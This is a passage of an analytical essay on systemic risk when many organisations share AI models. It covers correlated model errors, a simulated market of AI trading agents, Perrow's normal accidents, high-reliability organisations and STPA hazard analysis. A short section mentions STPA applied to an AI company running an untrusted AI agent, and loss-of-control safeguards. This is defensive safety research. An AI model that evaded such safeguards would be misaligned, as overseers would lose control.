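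So the benefits agency may not get an independent check by buying its second AI model from another company. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that when models judged which of two answers was better, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as between two of Google's. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. The agency might therefore get a more independent check from a different kind of model than from another leading one, although a weaker model would also miss more errors.

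Correlations between pairs can also understate how often all models fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 15 leading models were wrong on about 3 per cent of questions, far more than their pairwise correlations implied. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 22 questions. An agency with three checks needs to know how often all three fail, and it cannot calculate this from ρ alone.

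### A simulated market of AI advisers

Shared errors can do more damage when agents act on them in the same market. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value. The remaining parts of the decisions were correlated across models, so averaging over any number of models would still leave about half of a single model's variance.

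Language models then traded in a simulated market. With accurate information, the models' similar behaviour kept the price closer to the true value. When all the agents read commentary that falsely called the share overvalued and told them to trade accordingly, pricing errors grew to five to seven times those in a market of random traders. Each market used copies of one model, so the experiment does not show whether a mix of different models would have resisted the false commentary.

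In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) used this estimate of shared variance in a larger simulation of AI agents that manage people's savings. Each agent forms a view of the market, adjusts its client's portfolio, checks the risk and then trades, which moves prices. Many agents also follow automatic rules, such as selling when the market becomes more volatile or halving risky investments after a 15 per cent loss.

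Kohli, an independent researcher, based the underlying price movements on the returns of 20 large American companies from 1990 to 2022. Kohli took the providers' market shares from chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5 per cent, and set the agents to replace their holdings about once a year, close to what American households do. The main case assumes that the agents manage 5 per cent of the market, because large-scale data on such trading do not yet exist.

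However many clients the agents serve, their views are only as varied as those of a small number of independent investors:

1 / [(1 − h) × (c + (1 − c) × H)]

Here h is the share of the variance in views that comes from clients' personal circumstances, c is the share of the rest that all models have in common, and H is the chance that two random clients use the same provider. With h = 0.4, c = 0.48 and H = 0.66, the result is about 2.0. Even if no two clients shared a provider, it would be only 3.5, a limit Kohli calls the monoculture floor. Both figures depend heavily on the assumed value of h. If h were 0.8, the formula would give about 6 at today's concentration.

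To measure synchronised selling, Kohli looked at how far the agents' own trades pushed down the whole market over five days, in the worst 1 per cent of cases. In the main case the fall was at least 1.4 per cent. Kohli then tested several remedies:

| Remedy | Change in this fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | +0.2% (margin of error 5 points) |
| More personal advice (h = 0.8) | +6% |
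| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| A cap on the agents' total trading when it gets heavy | −35% |
| Different settings for each client's risk rules | −52% |
| Spread trades, a cap and different settings together | −63% |

Adding more model providers had little effect because the agents' views mostly lead them to move money between shares. If every agent prefers chipmakers to banks, chipmakers rise and banks fall, but the index barely moves. The whole market falls when agents reduce their holdings of all shares at once. The automatic risk rules make them do this whichever model they use. Varying the settings of these rules makes agents sell at different times.

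Variety helped much more when a single provider failed. False pessimism in a dominant provider's model pushed the market down by 1.05 per cent, compared with 0.19 per cent when the failing provider was one of ten equal providers. When all the providers received the same false news, their number made almost no difference.

The finding about variety follows partly from how Kohli built the simulation. A client's provider affects only the agent's opinions, while the risk rules are the same for every provider. If language models decided when to leave the market, the choice of model could matter more. The simulation also leaves out professional traders, who might buy when the agents sell or sell ahead of them.

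### Better testing and faster repair

Kolt and colleagues accept that sharing a model is efficient, because many users can split the cost of an expensive one. A supplier that serves 100 agencies also sees far more errors than any one agency would, can afford more testing, and can repair every copy with one update.

There is good evidence that one strong model can be more accurate than a varied group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three models beat the best single model by 0.06 percentage points and cost three times as much to run. In a job market simulated by Kim and colleagues, firms hired the best people when they used the latest models, even though these models' mistakes were more alike than those of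 a random mixture of models.

In their simulation, firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. But applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better, because they had more offers to choose from.

None of these studies measured how quickly suppliers repair faults. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in under 80 minutes, but many of the crashed computers had to be repaired by hand, which took some organisations days. The update had also reached those computers through the same channel that makes quick repairs possible.

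Whether sharing a model is worth the risk depends on how much worse it is for everyone to fail at once. Suppose that 100 agencies with separate models each have a 2 per cent chance of failing in a year, and that a better-tested shared model has a 1 per cent chance of failing them all together. Sharing reduces the expected number of failures from two a year to one. It is the better choice unless a simultaneous failure does more than twice the harm of 100 separate ones. If central repair also halves the length of each failure, and so the harm, that threshold rises to four times.

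Sharing a model would probably be better if the failures caused overpayments that agencies could later recover. It might not be if they wrongly stopped payments, because that harm grows faster than the number of families affected. An agency that considers only its own risk will choose the shared model in both cases, because its chance of failing falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Its analysis leaves out the extra harm from 100 simultaneous failures. Someone responsible for all the agencies would have to estimate that harm, and would first need to know which agencies use the same model.

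## Whether past disasters were unforeseeable or ignored

If a shared fault stops payments at 100 agencies on the same day, investigators will probably find an email from someone who had worried about it. They will find it harder to decide whether the email shows that the agencies could have recognised the danger at the time. If nobody could have, the agencies need better ways to find hazards, but a better risk model would have changed little if people recognised the danger and carried on. Hazards are states of a system that can lead to a loss under unfavourable conditions. Sociologists and engineers have argued about whether disasters were unforeseeable or ignored since a reactor partly melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979.

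### Complexity and coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote a paper for the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident and later a book, *Normal Accidents* (1984). He classified systems by whether their interactions are linear or complex and whether their coupling is tight or loose. When interactions are linear, operators can see and follow the effects of a failure, as when a machine stops halfway along an assembly line. When they are complex, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or that operators can't observe directly, for example because one component serves two subsystems. In a loosely coupled system, people can wait, change the order of steps or find a substitute.

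A chart in Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001) places many kinds of system along these dimensions, including:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, welfare agencies |

Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are prone to what Perrow called normal accidents. In these accidents, two or more failures, perhaps small ones, combine in a way that no designer anticipated. Operators cannot work out what is happening until the damage has spread. Such accidents can be very rare, but Perrow called them normal because the possibility is built into the system, however well people run it. He concluded that society should redesign, scale back or abandon systems of this kind if one accident could kill hundreds of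 people.

Welfare agencies are in a safer part of the chart. A caseworker who suspects a mistake can phone the claimant or reopen the file next week. Software that automatically stops payments based on another agency's data leaves less room for such checks and moves the agency closer to the nuclear plant on the chart.

### Three Mile Island

Perrow described what happened in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). The accident probably began when a faulty valve let water into equipment that treated the plant's water supply. A relief valve in the reactor's cooling system then opened and stuck open, so cooling water escaped. A control room indicator showed the valve as closed, but it registered only that the signal to close had been sent.

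Emergency pumps began forcing water in. The operators saw the level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates pressure in the cooling system, and feared that it would fill and damage the system. They had no gauge for the water level in the core, so they followed their training and cut the emergency flow by about half while the core was running short of water. So many alarms were sounding that they had to switch some off. More than half of the core melted. By Perrow's count, four failures had combined, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone.

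However, engineers had described much of this sequence beforehand. In September 1977, the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut the emergency flow. That reactor was running at about 9 per cent of capacity, and its core was not damaged. An engineer from the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, investigated and wrote a memo suggesting that the company warn every plant with the same equipment. His colleagues kept raising the issue for months. Eventually a manager told one of them at the water cooler that there was no problem, without making clear which problem he meant. An engineer at another utility had separately sent the regulator and the manufacturer a report describing the danger.

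Perrow replied that such warnings stand out only in hindsight. Utilities sent the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year. Suppose five of them described a fault that could wreck a reactor, and a reviewer flagged 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. She would flag about 204 reports, only four of which described such a fault. The experts also disagreed about the remedy, and some at Babcock & Wilcox thought keeping the emergency flow on would itself be dangerous. After the accident the company told plants to keep it on, but within months that instruction proved dangerous at another plant, and the company revised it.

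This reply works better for the 2,000 reports than for the memo, which concerned an event that had already happened and called for one specific decision from the company. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, went further, arguing that management failures, especially in passing on information, readily explain the accident. The experts' disagreement is still good evidence that the right action was unclear, but Three Mile Island, Perrow's main example, also involved a good deal of neglect.

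### Hazards that people knew about

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that close examination of disasters shows people knew of the hazards and failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. They call it a misconception that disasters are freak results of unforeseeable interactions.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 because a rubber seal in one of its rockets failed in the cold. A few engineers understood the hazard and had repeatedly warned against launching below the rockets' design temperature, but they lacked the authority to stop the launch, and it went ahead because of pressures at NASA and its contractor. Kroll and colleagues draw on the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who found a "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a defect because it has not yet done visible harm. A record of safe flights can mislead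 people in this way. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight, but even if every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been about 38 per cent.

Boeing's 737 MAX is a clearer example of bad incentives. Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down, and according to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led the company to suppress many of the related safety activities. It told regulators that the system had worked well in a military tanker, but the version in the MAX had important differences that pilots did not know about. Two crashes killed 346 people. After the first, in October 2018, the American aviation regulator estimated that the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. Despite having a suitable risk estimate, the regulator judged that warning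 pilots was enough and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

The health-care algorithm fits the argument less well. American hospitals used it to choose patients for extra care, and it predicted medical costs on the assumption that sicker people cost more. Black patients spend less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. The developers were concerned about bias but, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge, did not see that using costs as the target concealed it. They were unaware of the problem, but a simple test could have revealed it. Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues exposed it in 2019 by comparing the algorithm's scores with patients' health records. They calculated that removing the bias would raise the proportion of Black patients among those selected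 automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Silicon Valley Bank, also discussed in the paper, is a better example of neglect. A stress test run by its risk department showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank, and the department then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, losses on bonds set off the run that destroyed the bank.

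These cases show that neglect can cause disasters, but not how often it does. Kroll and colleagues chose cases in which something went wrong, so the cases cannot show how many similar warnings people ignored without consequence. Perrow also accepted much of their argument. In his encyclopedia entry, he called Challenger, Chernobyl and two other famous disasters avoidable results of large mistakes, and he blamed preventable accidents partly on production pressure. The two sides classify Chernobyl in opposite ways, since Kroll and colleagues also use it as an example of parts that worked as intended but combined disastrously. They still disagree about how many accidents are unforeseeable and whether good management can prevent those too.

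### Organisations that rarely fail

*Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) describes three "high-reliability organisations", which do dangerous work that seldom goes wrong: American air traffic control, the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and a Californian electricity company. All three ran complex, tightly coupled systems far more reliably than existing theories of organisation predicted.

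Perrow argued that tight coupling requires central control, because processes move too fast for consultation, while complexity requires local control, because only people near a fault can make sense of it. He doubted that one organisation could have both. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, explain how high-reliability organisations come close to doing so. They set goals and safety culture centrally, train people constantly, often in simulations, and leave many decisions to those on the spot. On aircraft carriers, even the lowest-ranking person on deck could halt flights. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, found that the ships performed very well with young crews, although half of their officers left each year.

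The Navy's aircraft losses fell from 776 in 1954 to seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. These totals are not adjusted for how much the Navy flew or how far its planes and ships had improved.

Perrow's supporters can point to the political scientist Scott Sagan, who applied both theories to accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. According to Perrow, Sagan found that the interests of groups within the military often prevented learning, and that backup devices could do more harm than good. The researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control had also picked them for their good records, and *Organizing for Reliability* describes both as subunits of larger organisations. A well-run flight deck is therefore limited evidence about a whole navy, and even weaker evidence about an AI company that changes its product every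 few weeks.

Williams and Yampolskiy report an attempt to reconcile the two theories by taking time into account. A reliable organisation slowly drifts from its procedures as people find quicker ways to work. The drift does little harm until an emergency requires close coordination that the staff no longer practise. On this view, an accident may be inevitable in the long run but not matter in practice, because the system may be retired first. A plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year has about a 4 per cent chance of one in 40 years. But 400 such plants would have an accident every two and a half years on average, so an AI product used in thousands of offices needs a much lower accident rate per office.

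### Whether complexity explains anything

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt applied similar reasoning to AI in a 2023 essay, "Complex systems are hard to control". He argued that neural networks resemble markets and ecosystems, where straightforward attempts at control have unintended results. For example, a city builds roads to relieve congestion, and the roads attract more drivers.

A reader objected that the claim that complex systems are hard to control is partly circular, because people call a system complex when they find it hard to understand, and a system that is hard to understand is also hard to control. Steinhardt mostly avoided this problem by defining a complex adaptive system by its structure, not by how hard it is to control. But he also relied on emergence, whose definition refers to difficulty. Perrow's account has a similar problem because it includes "limited understanding"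 among the marks of complexity. Researchers can avoid the circularity by measuring features such as shared components and available slack before any accident, then checking whether they predict accidents. Perrow cites one study of the petroleum industry that did this and supported his theory.

The same reader pointed out that Steinhardt's examples mostly involve a single attempt at control. A city whose new road fills up can introduce a toll, then raise it if it is too low. This is a strong objection. Flying became much safer as engineers learned from crashes, and Perrow accepted that most systems become more linear or more loosely coupled over time.

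However, repeated attempts help only if people survive the early failures, interpret them correctly and learn faster than the system changes. The beer game's players got new figures every week and still over-ordered. Someone with authority also has to act on the lesson. The incident at Davis-Besse gave the nuclear industry the kind of feedback the objection relies on, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

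### Finding hazards and acting on them

The practical difference is easiest to see in a simple formula:

share of hazards removed = share found × share of those acted on

Suppose a benefits agency finds 90 per cent of the hazards in its AI system but acts on only 20 per cent of those it finds. It then removes 18 per cent of all the hazards. If better testing helped it find 95 per cent, it would remove 19 per cent. If managers instead acted on 40 per cent of the hazards already found, it would remove 36 per cent. An agency that finds only 10 per cent of its hazards and acts on nearly all of them would gain more from better forecasting and testing.

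The two figures also affect each other, because staff who see their reports ignored stop making them. In the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the record of an American workshop, Cristina Banks warned that rewarding people for having no accidents can discourage them from reporting any. Amy Edmondson listed other reasons for silence, including hierarchy and the fear of seeming incompetent. An agency that receives few hazard reports may therefore have a reporting problem that better tests alone would not solve.

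Appointing an official critic is not enough either. Kroll and colleagues argue that critics need independence, information, protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions. They describe one way to give safety staff such influence, the "error budget" that large internet companies use. If a service has to work 99.9 per cent of the time, it may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. When it has used up that time, engineers can hold back new features. Managers can often overrule them, but the process makes this deliberately difficult. Managers must commit to the method before they know which launch it will delay. It also suits outages, which cost the company money, better than wrongly stopped payments, which may cost the agency nothing.

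### Evidence in an AI case

If an AI system wrongly stops payments to 20,000 families and the agency claims that nobody could have known, an investigator would first look for what people wrote before the failure. A general remark that AI might harm poor claimants proves little compared with a dated test report showing that the system rejects claims with a missing postcode, especially if that report reached someone who could have delayed the launch.

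Anyone judging whether a disaster was foreseeable would also need to see warnings that came to nothing. Perrow complained that investigators who find two conditions behind an accident never examine the plants that had both conditions and no accident. To correct for hindsight, a researcher could take the files of 20 agencies, including one whose launch failed, remove anything written after that launch, and ask experts which system was about to fail. If they choose correctly no more than 1 time in 20, the warning was clear only afterwards. If most of them choose correctly, the agency's managers could probably have recognised the danger too.

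The repair can also help show whether a disaster was unforeseeable or ignored. If the organization fixes the fault within days using information it already had, neglect is more likely, as when Babcock & Wilcox quickly sent out its old memo after Three Mile Island. If engineers need months of research to find the cause, ignorance is the better explanation. But managers may choose to remain ignorant by refusing a test because a bad result would delay the launch, or by changing a model's assumptions after an unwelcome answer, as at Silicon Valley Bank. Investigators should therefore look for rejected proposals as well as ignored warnings.

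Some of this evidence may not exist. Kroll and colleagues note that programming tools automatically save every version of the code, while developers record their reasons for changing a system's goals haphazardly, if at all. An agency that wants to learn from a failure has to start recording those reasons before the failure happens. Its staff also have to use the records in their daily work, or record-keeping becomes a formality.

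If the evidence points to ignorance, the agency may want to add another check. Perrow would be wary, because safeguards make a system more complex and can create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. But Kroll and colleagues side with the engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that extra controls can help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking the controls against that model.

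## Hazard analysis of the whole system with STPA

Leveson, who works at MIT, advises deriving controls from a model of the whole system and offers a method for doing so, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Engineers have used STPA on aircraft, cars and railways, and researchers have recently begun to apply it to AI. The method is based on an account of accidents that she published in 2004 as *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*.

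### Safety as a control problem

Older methods of hazard analysis mostly treat an accident as a chain of failures, in which one part breaks and causes trouble for the next. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes accidents that do not fit this picture. A rental company in Washington state had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the rental cars disabled themselves during the crossing. The ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks had pulled them off, even though every part of the cars and ferries had worked as designed.

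In Leveson's account, losses occur when nobody enforces a constraint on the system's behaviour, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft. A broken part is only one possible cause. Safety is therefore a problem of control, and the controller may be a person, a program or an organisation. Controllers influence a process through control actions, such as commands and rules, and learn about it through feedback.

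A controller also needs a process model, which is its representation of the state of the thing it controls. A human controller's process model is a mental model, while a program's may be a few stored values. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a lander whose legs vibrate as they open and set off the touchdown sensors. The computer's stored value then shows that the craft is on the ground, so the computer switches off the thrusters in mid-air. This is the most likely explanation for the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999.

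In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson argues that most software-related losses come from flawed requirements. The program does what its developers intended, but their assumptions about the conditions it would meet were wrong or incomplete. Testing a program against its specification will not reveal this kind of mistake, because the mistake is in the specification.

### Four steps, from losses to scenarios

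Suppose a region with eight hospitals buys an AI system to assign emergency patients to beds. Ambulance crews and doctors enter each patient's condition, hospital records supply the number of free beds, and the system picks a ward. A coordinator at each hospital can refuse a patient. A regional duty manager can switch the system off and return to assigning beds by telephone.

The analysts first ask the people with a stake in the system which losses they want to prevent. One such loss is a patient dying or suffering lasting harm because they did not get timely care. The analysts then list hazards that could lead to that loss, such as a patient being on the way to a ward that cannot treat them. A traffic jam is an unfavourable condition that can turn this hazard into a death, but it is not itself a hazard because the region has no control over it. Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that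 the system must never send a patient to a ward without a free, staffed and suitable bed.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who can direct whom and what feedback each controller receives. Downward arrows stand for control actions and upward arrows for feedback. Drawing it may reveal gaps. For example, if no arrow leads from the ambulances back to the AI system, the system cannot detect that a crew has taken a patient elsewhere.

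In the third step, the analysts take each control action and ask when it would be unsafe. STPA distinguishes four types of unsafe control action, and two of the system's actions, assigning a bed and holding it for a patient on the way, supply examples of all four:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The system assigns no bed to a stroke patient although a suitable one is free |
| Given when harmful | It assigns a patient to an intensive care unit that is full |
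| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | It sends a patient before the previous one has left the bed |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It releases a bed while the patient is still in the ambulance, or holds it for someone who has gone elsewhere |

The analysts repeat this for the coordinators and the duty manager. A coordinator who accepts a patient when the ward is full also takes an unsafe control action.

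The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might act unsafely or why a correct instruction might not take effect. This step uses most of the detailed knowledge of the hospitals.

### A bed count that is an hour old

Suppose the hospitals' records send out bed counts once an hour. At 2 p.m. an intensive care unit reports two free beds. By 2:40 the hospital has filled both with its own surgical patients. At 2:55 the AI system assigns the unit a patient from 40 kilometres away, because its specification requires it to choose the nearest suitable ward with a free bed in the latest count. The 3 p.m. count shows the unit as full, but the system does not recheck patients it has already assigned. When the ambulance arrives at 3:30, the unit has no bed for the patient.

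The software worked as specified throughout, but its process model showed two free beds when the unit had none. The analysts also have to explain why nobody corrected the error. The coordinator might have refused the patient, but her screen uses the same hourly count. The supplier had tested the system on counts that were seconds old and assumed every customer's counts would be as recent.

The scenario leads to requirements that the system display the age of each count, reject any count older than five minutes, and recheck assignments while the patient is on the way. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), a health-care application of STPA, recommends wording such requirements so that engineers can test them. The standard causes it considers for unsafe actions by staff include missing, delayed or unclear feedback.

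More up-to-date counts would not remove every mismatch. If the system does not subtract the patients it has already sent, it can assign three people to one bed within five minutes, much as players in the beer game forgot the beer already on its way. Nurses may also notice that every bed they report goes to an outside patient, and delay reporting a bed they want for someone on their own ward. The count is then wrong even if it arrives on time. Tests with accurate counts would not reveal this, so the analysts have to ask nurses how they would use the system.

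### Managers, the supplier and the regulator

The same diagram can extend upwards. Leveson and Stephanopoulos, writing about chemical plants, include constraints on managers, regulators, insurers and legislators. In the hospital region, managers decide on staffing and on how full the wards should be. The supplier releases updates, and the regulator approves the system and can order its withdrawal.

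These controllers also have process models, which may be as out of date as the bed count. The managers receive a monthly report that shows average waiting times have fallen, but not how many patients arrived at full wards. The supplier hears about software crashes, and the regulator hears about deaths. So nobody with the money or authority to order faster bed counts learns that faster counts are needed. These controllers' unsafe control actions fall into the same four types. For instance, managers may fail to suspend the system after refusals double, or the supplier may release an update before the wards have received new instructions.

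A control diagram can show who is responsible for responding to feedback, but the analysts cannot make that person respond. Leveson notes that company audits at the Texas City refinery had identified serious risks but led to no intervention before the 2005 explosion that killed 15 workers.

Leveson also proposes monitoring the assumptions behind an analysis for early warning of accidents, because accidents usually follow a change that makes one of them false. In its safety case, the region assumes that bed counts are less than five minutes old. It can monitor the share of counts that are older, which will probably reveal a problem well before the number of deaths does.

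### Fault trees and functional resonance

An analyst could also study the hospitals with a fault tree. She would put "patient reaches a full unit" at the top, and below it two conditions that must both hold: the bed count is wrong, and the coordinator does not notice. As with the benefits agency's three checks, she could not simply multiply the two probabilities, because the coordinator reads the same count.

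Leveson and Thomas argue that splitting a system into parts works only if the parts behave independently, behave the same alone as together, have no feedback loops, and interact in ways that analysts can examine in pairs. Fault-tree analysts can handle some exceptions to these conditions. For example, one who knows about the hourly count can include it and correct the probability. The larger difference is that someone drawing a fault tree usually asks what has to fail, and so may never consider a program that is working properly, while someone using STPA has to ask when each ordinary decision would be dangerous.

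The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which starts from everyday work. Analysts divide the work into functions, such as cleaning a bed or reporting it free, and describe each function by its input, output, preconditions, resources, timing and controls. Then they examine how each function varies on normal days and how the variations might combine. On a busy afternoon, for example, the cleaners may fall a little behind, the nurses may report a little late and more patients than usual may arrive. Each deviation is harmless alone, but together they can result in patients arriving at beds that are not ready. Hollnagel compares this to resonance, in which small vibrations reinforce one another.

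FRAM suits work that people constantly adjust, because it does not require analysts to decide who controls whom. STPA helps analysts more directly to set requirements and identify who is responsible for meeting them. A hospital might use FRAM to learn how nurses report beds in practice, then use STPA to decide how the software must account for it.

### Dobbe's argument about AI

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Roel Dobbe (2022) of Delft University of Technology urges AI developers to adopt this whole tradition, known as system safety. He objects that research on AI safety concentrates on the model and its training. In predictive policing, for example, engineers can adjust a model so that its predictions meet a test of fairness, but changing the model alone would not prevent officers from making more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police. Records of those arrests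 then become training data for the next model.

Dobbe's central distinction in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) is between reliability and safety. He points out that weather forecasts are often wrong but flying is still safe, because pilots receive new measurements and train for sudden changes. Conversely, a highly accurate facial recognition system can do great harm when someone wants to use it to persecute a minority.

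Dobbe also warns against relying on a human to catch the errors. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its supervising driver was looking at her phone. Investigators named her conduct as the probable cause but also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a lack of precautions against complacency. A coordinator in the hospital region who has approved 500 correct assignments in a row could become complacent too.

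Dobbe's main public-sector example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly with the help of a risk classification system. He judges the case by four things a controller needs: a goal that includes safety constraints, the power to act, a way to observe the process, and a model of it. The authorities had the power to act, but they relied on illegitimate data, had no model of what a false accusation does to a family, and had not built in safeguards against false accusations. Dobbe argues that the hazard would have become apparent if they had included the families' health and finances in their process model.

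That is plausible, though easier to say in hindsight. The first step of STPA depends on which losses the people in charge want to prevent. Officials who did not count the ruin of a wrongly accused family as a loss would have left it off the list, and Dobbe describes the system as part of a wider policy that dehumanised families. He accepts that system safety methods can entrench existing power, and asks for vulnerable people to take part in the decisions.

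The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by 96 experts, defines safety mainly as the avoidance of harmful outputs. In his 2025 paper, Dobbe objects that a model cannot be safe in isolation and calls safe general-purpose AI an "oxymoron". The first point is convincing, since the same bed-assignment model would be dangerous with old counts and much safer with fresh ones. The second does not follow, because if only whole systems can be safe or unsafe, some systems built on a general-purpose model may be safe. Dobbe's better argument is that the developers of such a model are far removed from the people who know the ward where it will run. This supports his advice to prefer simpler, purpose-built models where lives are at stake.

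### Applications to AI systems

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA to analyse software that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare. Dobbe is a co-author, and the study comes from his university. The software, Avola, applies written legal rules and does not learn from data. The city describes it in a public register of algorithms. The researchers interviewed or held workshops with eight people. Four were from the city, two were from the office of the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between citizens and the city, and two were from civil society organisations. Six of the eight added whatever they thought was missing to a large printed map of the system. The researchers then merged the six maps and did the rest of the analysis themselves.

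One of the resulting scenarios, like the hour-old bed count, involves outdated data. An ombudsman employee suggested that Avola might work from old records about a citizen. Caseworkers may trust the output because they see the software as simply applying the law, and a participant wondered whether time pressure and having to justify any disagreement would further discourage them from challenging it. The citizen could then lose benefits they are entitled to.

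In a second scenario, which follows from the first, the citizen complains, but the city handles each complaint separately, so nobody notices that many have the same cause and nobody asks the developer for a correction. The city's own impact assessment did not track error rates. According to the assessment, errors happened, but so rarely that "no number can be attached to it". An ombudsman or a court would therefore have little evidence.

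According to de Troya and colleagues, the register alone would not have revealed these hazards. But the register is meant to inform the public, so it is a weak baseline for comparison. The study does not show whether the same people would have found the same hazards in an ordinary discussion, and nobody has observed the scenarios in the city. The developer did not take part, so some safeguards that seem to be missing may exist but not appear in the city's documents.

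In another application, Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, worked through the four steps for an AI company that uses an untrusted AI agent in its own research, and identified technical, human and organisational causes that an unstructured analysis might miss. To show that the method takes a reasonable amount of work, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that, if found earlier, would probably have allowed Google to prevent at least four major incidents. That is a large benefit for less than one person-year of work. However, the claim about prevented incidents rests on a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, and Thomas, who helped to write the handbook, was also an author of the Google report.

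Machine learning also makes STPA harder to apply. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) notes that engineers usually apply STPA to systems whose capabilities stay the same. It therefore adds a class of loss scenarios in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the safeguards. For example, the hospitals' supplier might retrain its model on data from a mild winter, and the model might then send more patients to small wards that cannot cope in a severe winter. *RL-STPA* (2026) likewise finds that STPA's steps map clearly onto engineered parts but need reinterpreting for behaviour a system has learned by trial and error.

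Constraints can also be easy to write but hard to apply. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the rule that safeguards must at all times match or exceed an AI model's actual capabilities. This is sensible, but harder to follow than the hospital's five-minute rule, which requires only a clock. A company must be able to measure the model's capabilities, which is often the main problem.

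### The diagram and the people who draw it

A control structure is also a simplified risk model. In the hospital case, it might leave out family doctors who learn to exaggerate how urgent their patients' cases are, or a neighbouring region that uses the same supplier. STPA does not assume that failures are independent, because analysts do not multiply probabilities. However, they must still draw a boundary around the system, and the method does not guarantee that their list of scenarios is complete.

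The ombudsman staff in the Dutch study had a related objection. One said the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. The staff added less to the map than the other participants did, and their office is more interested in what happens to the citizen than in how the system works.

The best reply is that constraints can protect against causes that nobody listed. *Beyond Normal Accidents* argues that engineers usually cannot predict every accident scenario in a complex system but can prevent whole classes of accident. Software that rejects any count older than five minutes does so whether a broken cable, a slow server or a public holiday caused the delay. This also partly answers Perrow, since engineers can block a hazard without foreseeing each combination of failures that leads to it. They still have to recognise the hazard, and the five-minute rule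 does not protect against a fresh count that a nurse has falsified.

Results also depend on who does the analysis. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal procedure for the last step, partly because newcomers get stuck there and partly to help reviewers find gaps. In response to the charge of subjectivity, Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best available guide when data are scarce and the possible harm is severe. This is a fair defence against a demand for numbers, but it does not show that two competent teams would produce similar results.

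A hospital region could test this by giving two teams the same documents. Suppose one team finds 40 loss scenarios and the other finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's scenarios, so if the teams worked independently, its 30 are probably about half of the total. The total would then be roughly 60, of which the teams have found 50 between them. If only 8 scenarios were on both lists, the same reasoning would give a total of 150, and most would still be missing. Biologists use this method to estimate fish populations. The true number of scenarios is probably higher than either estimate, because teams with the same training tend to overlook the same things.

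### Whether analysts find more hazards with STPA

Leveson and Thomas write in their handbook that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, and took less time and money. They add that in some cases the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only STPA identified its cause. The handbook supports these claims by referring readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops. Eight years later, Leveson wrote that scientific evaluations and comparisons with traditional tools "are beginning", which suggests that the earlier evidence was thinner than the handbook implied.

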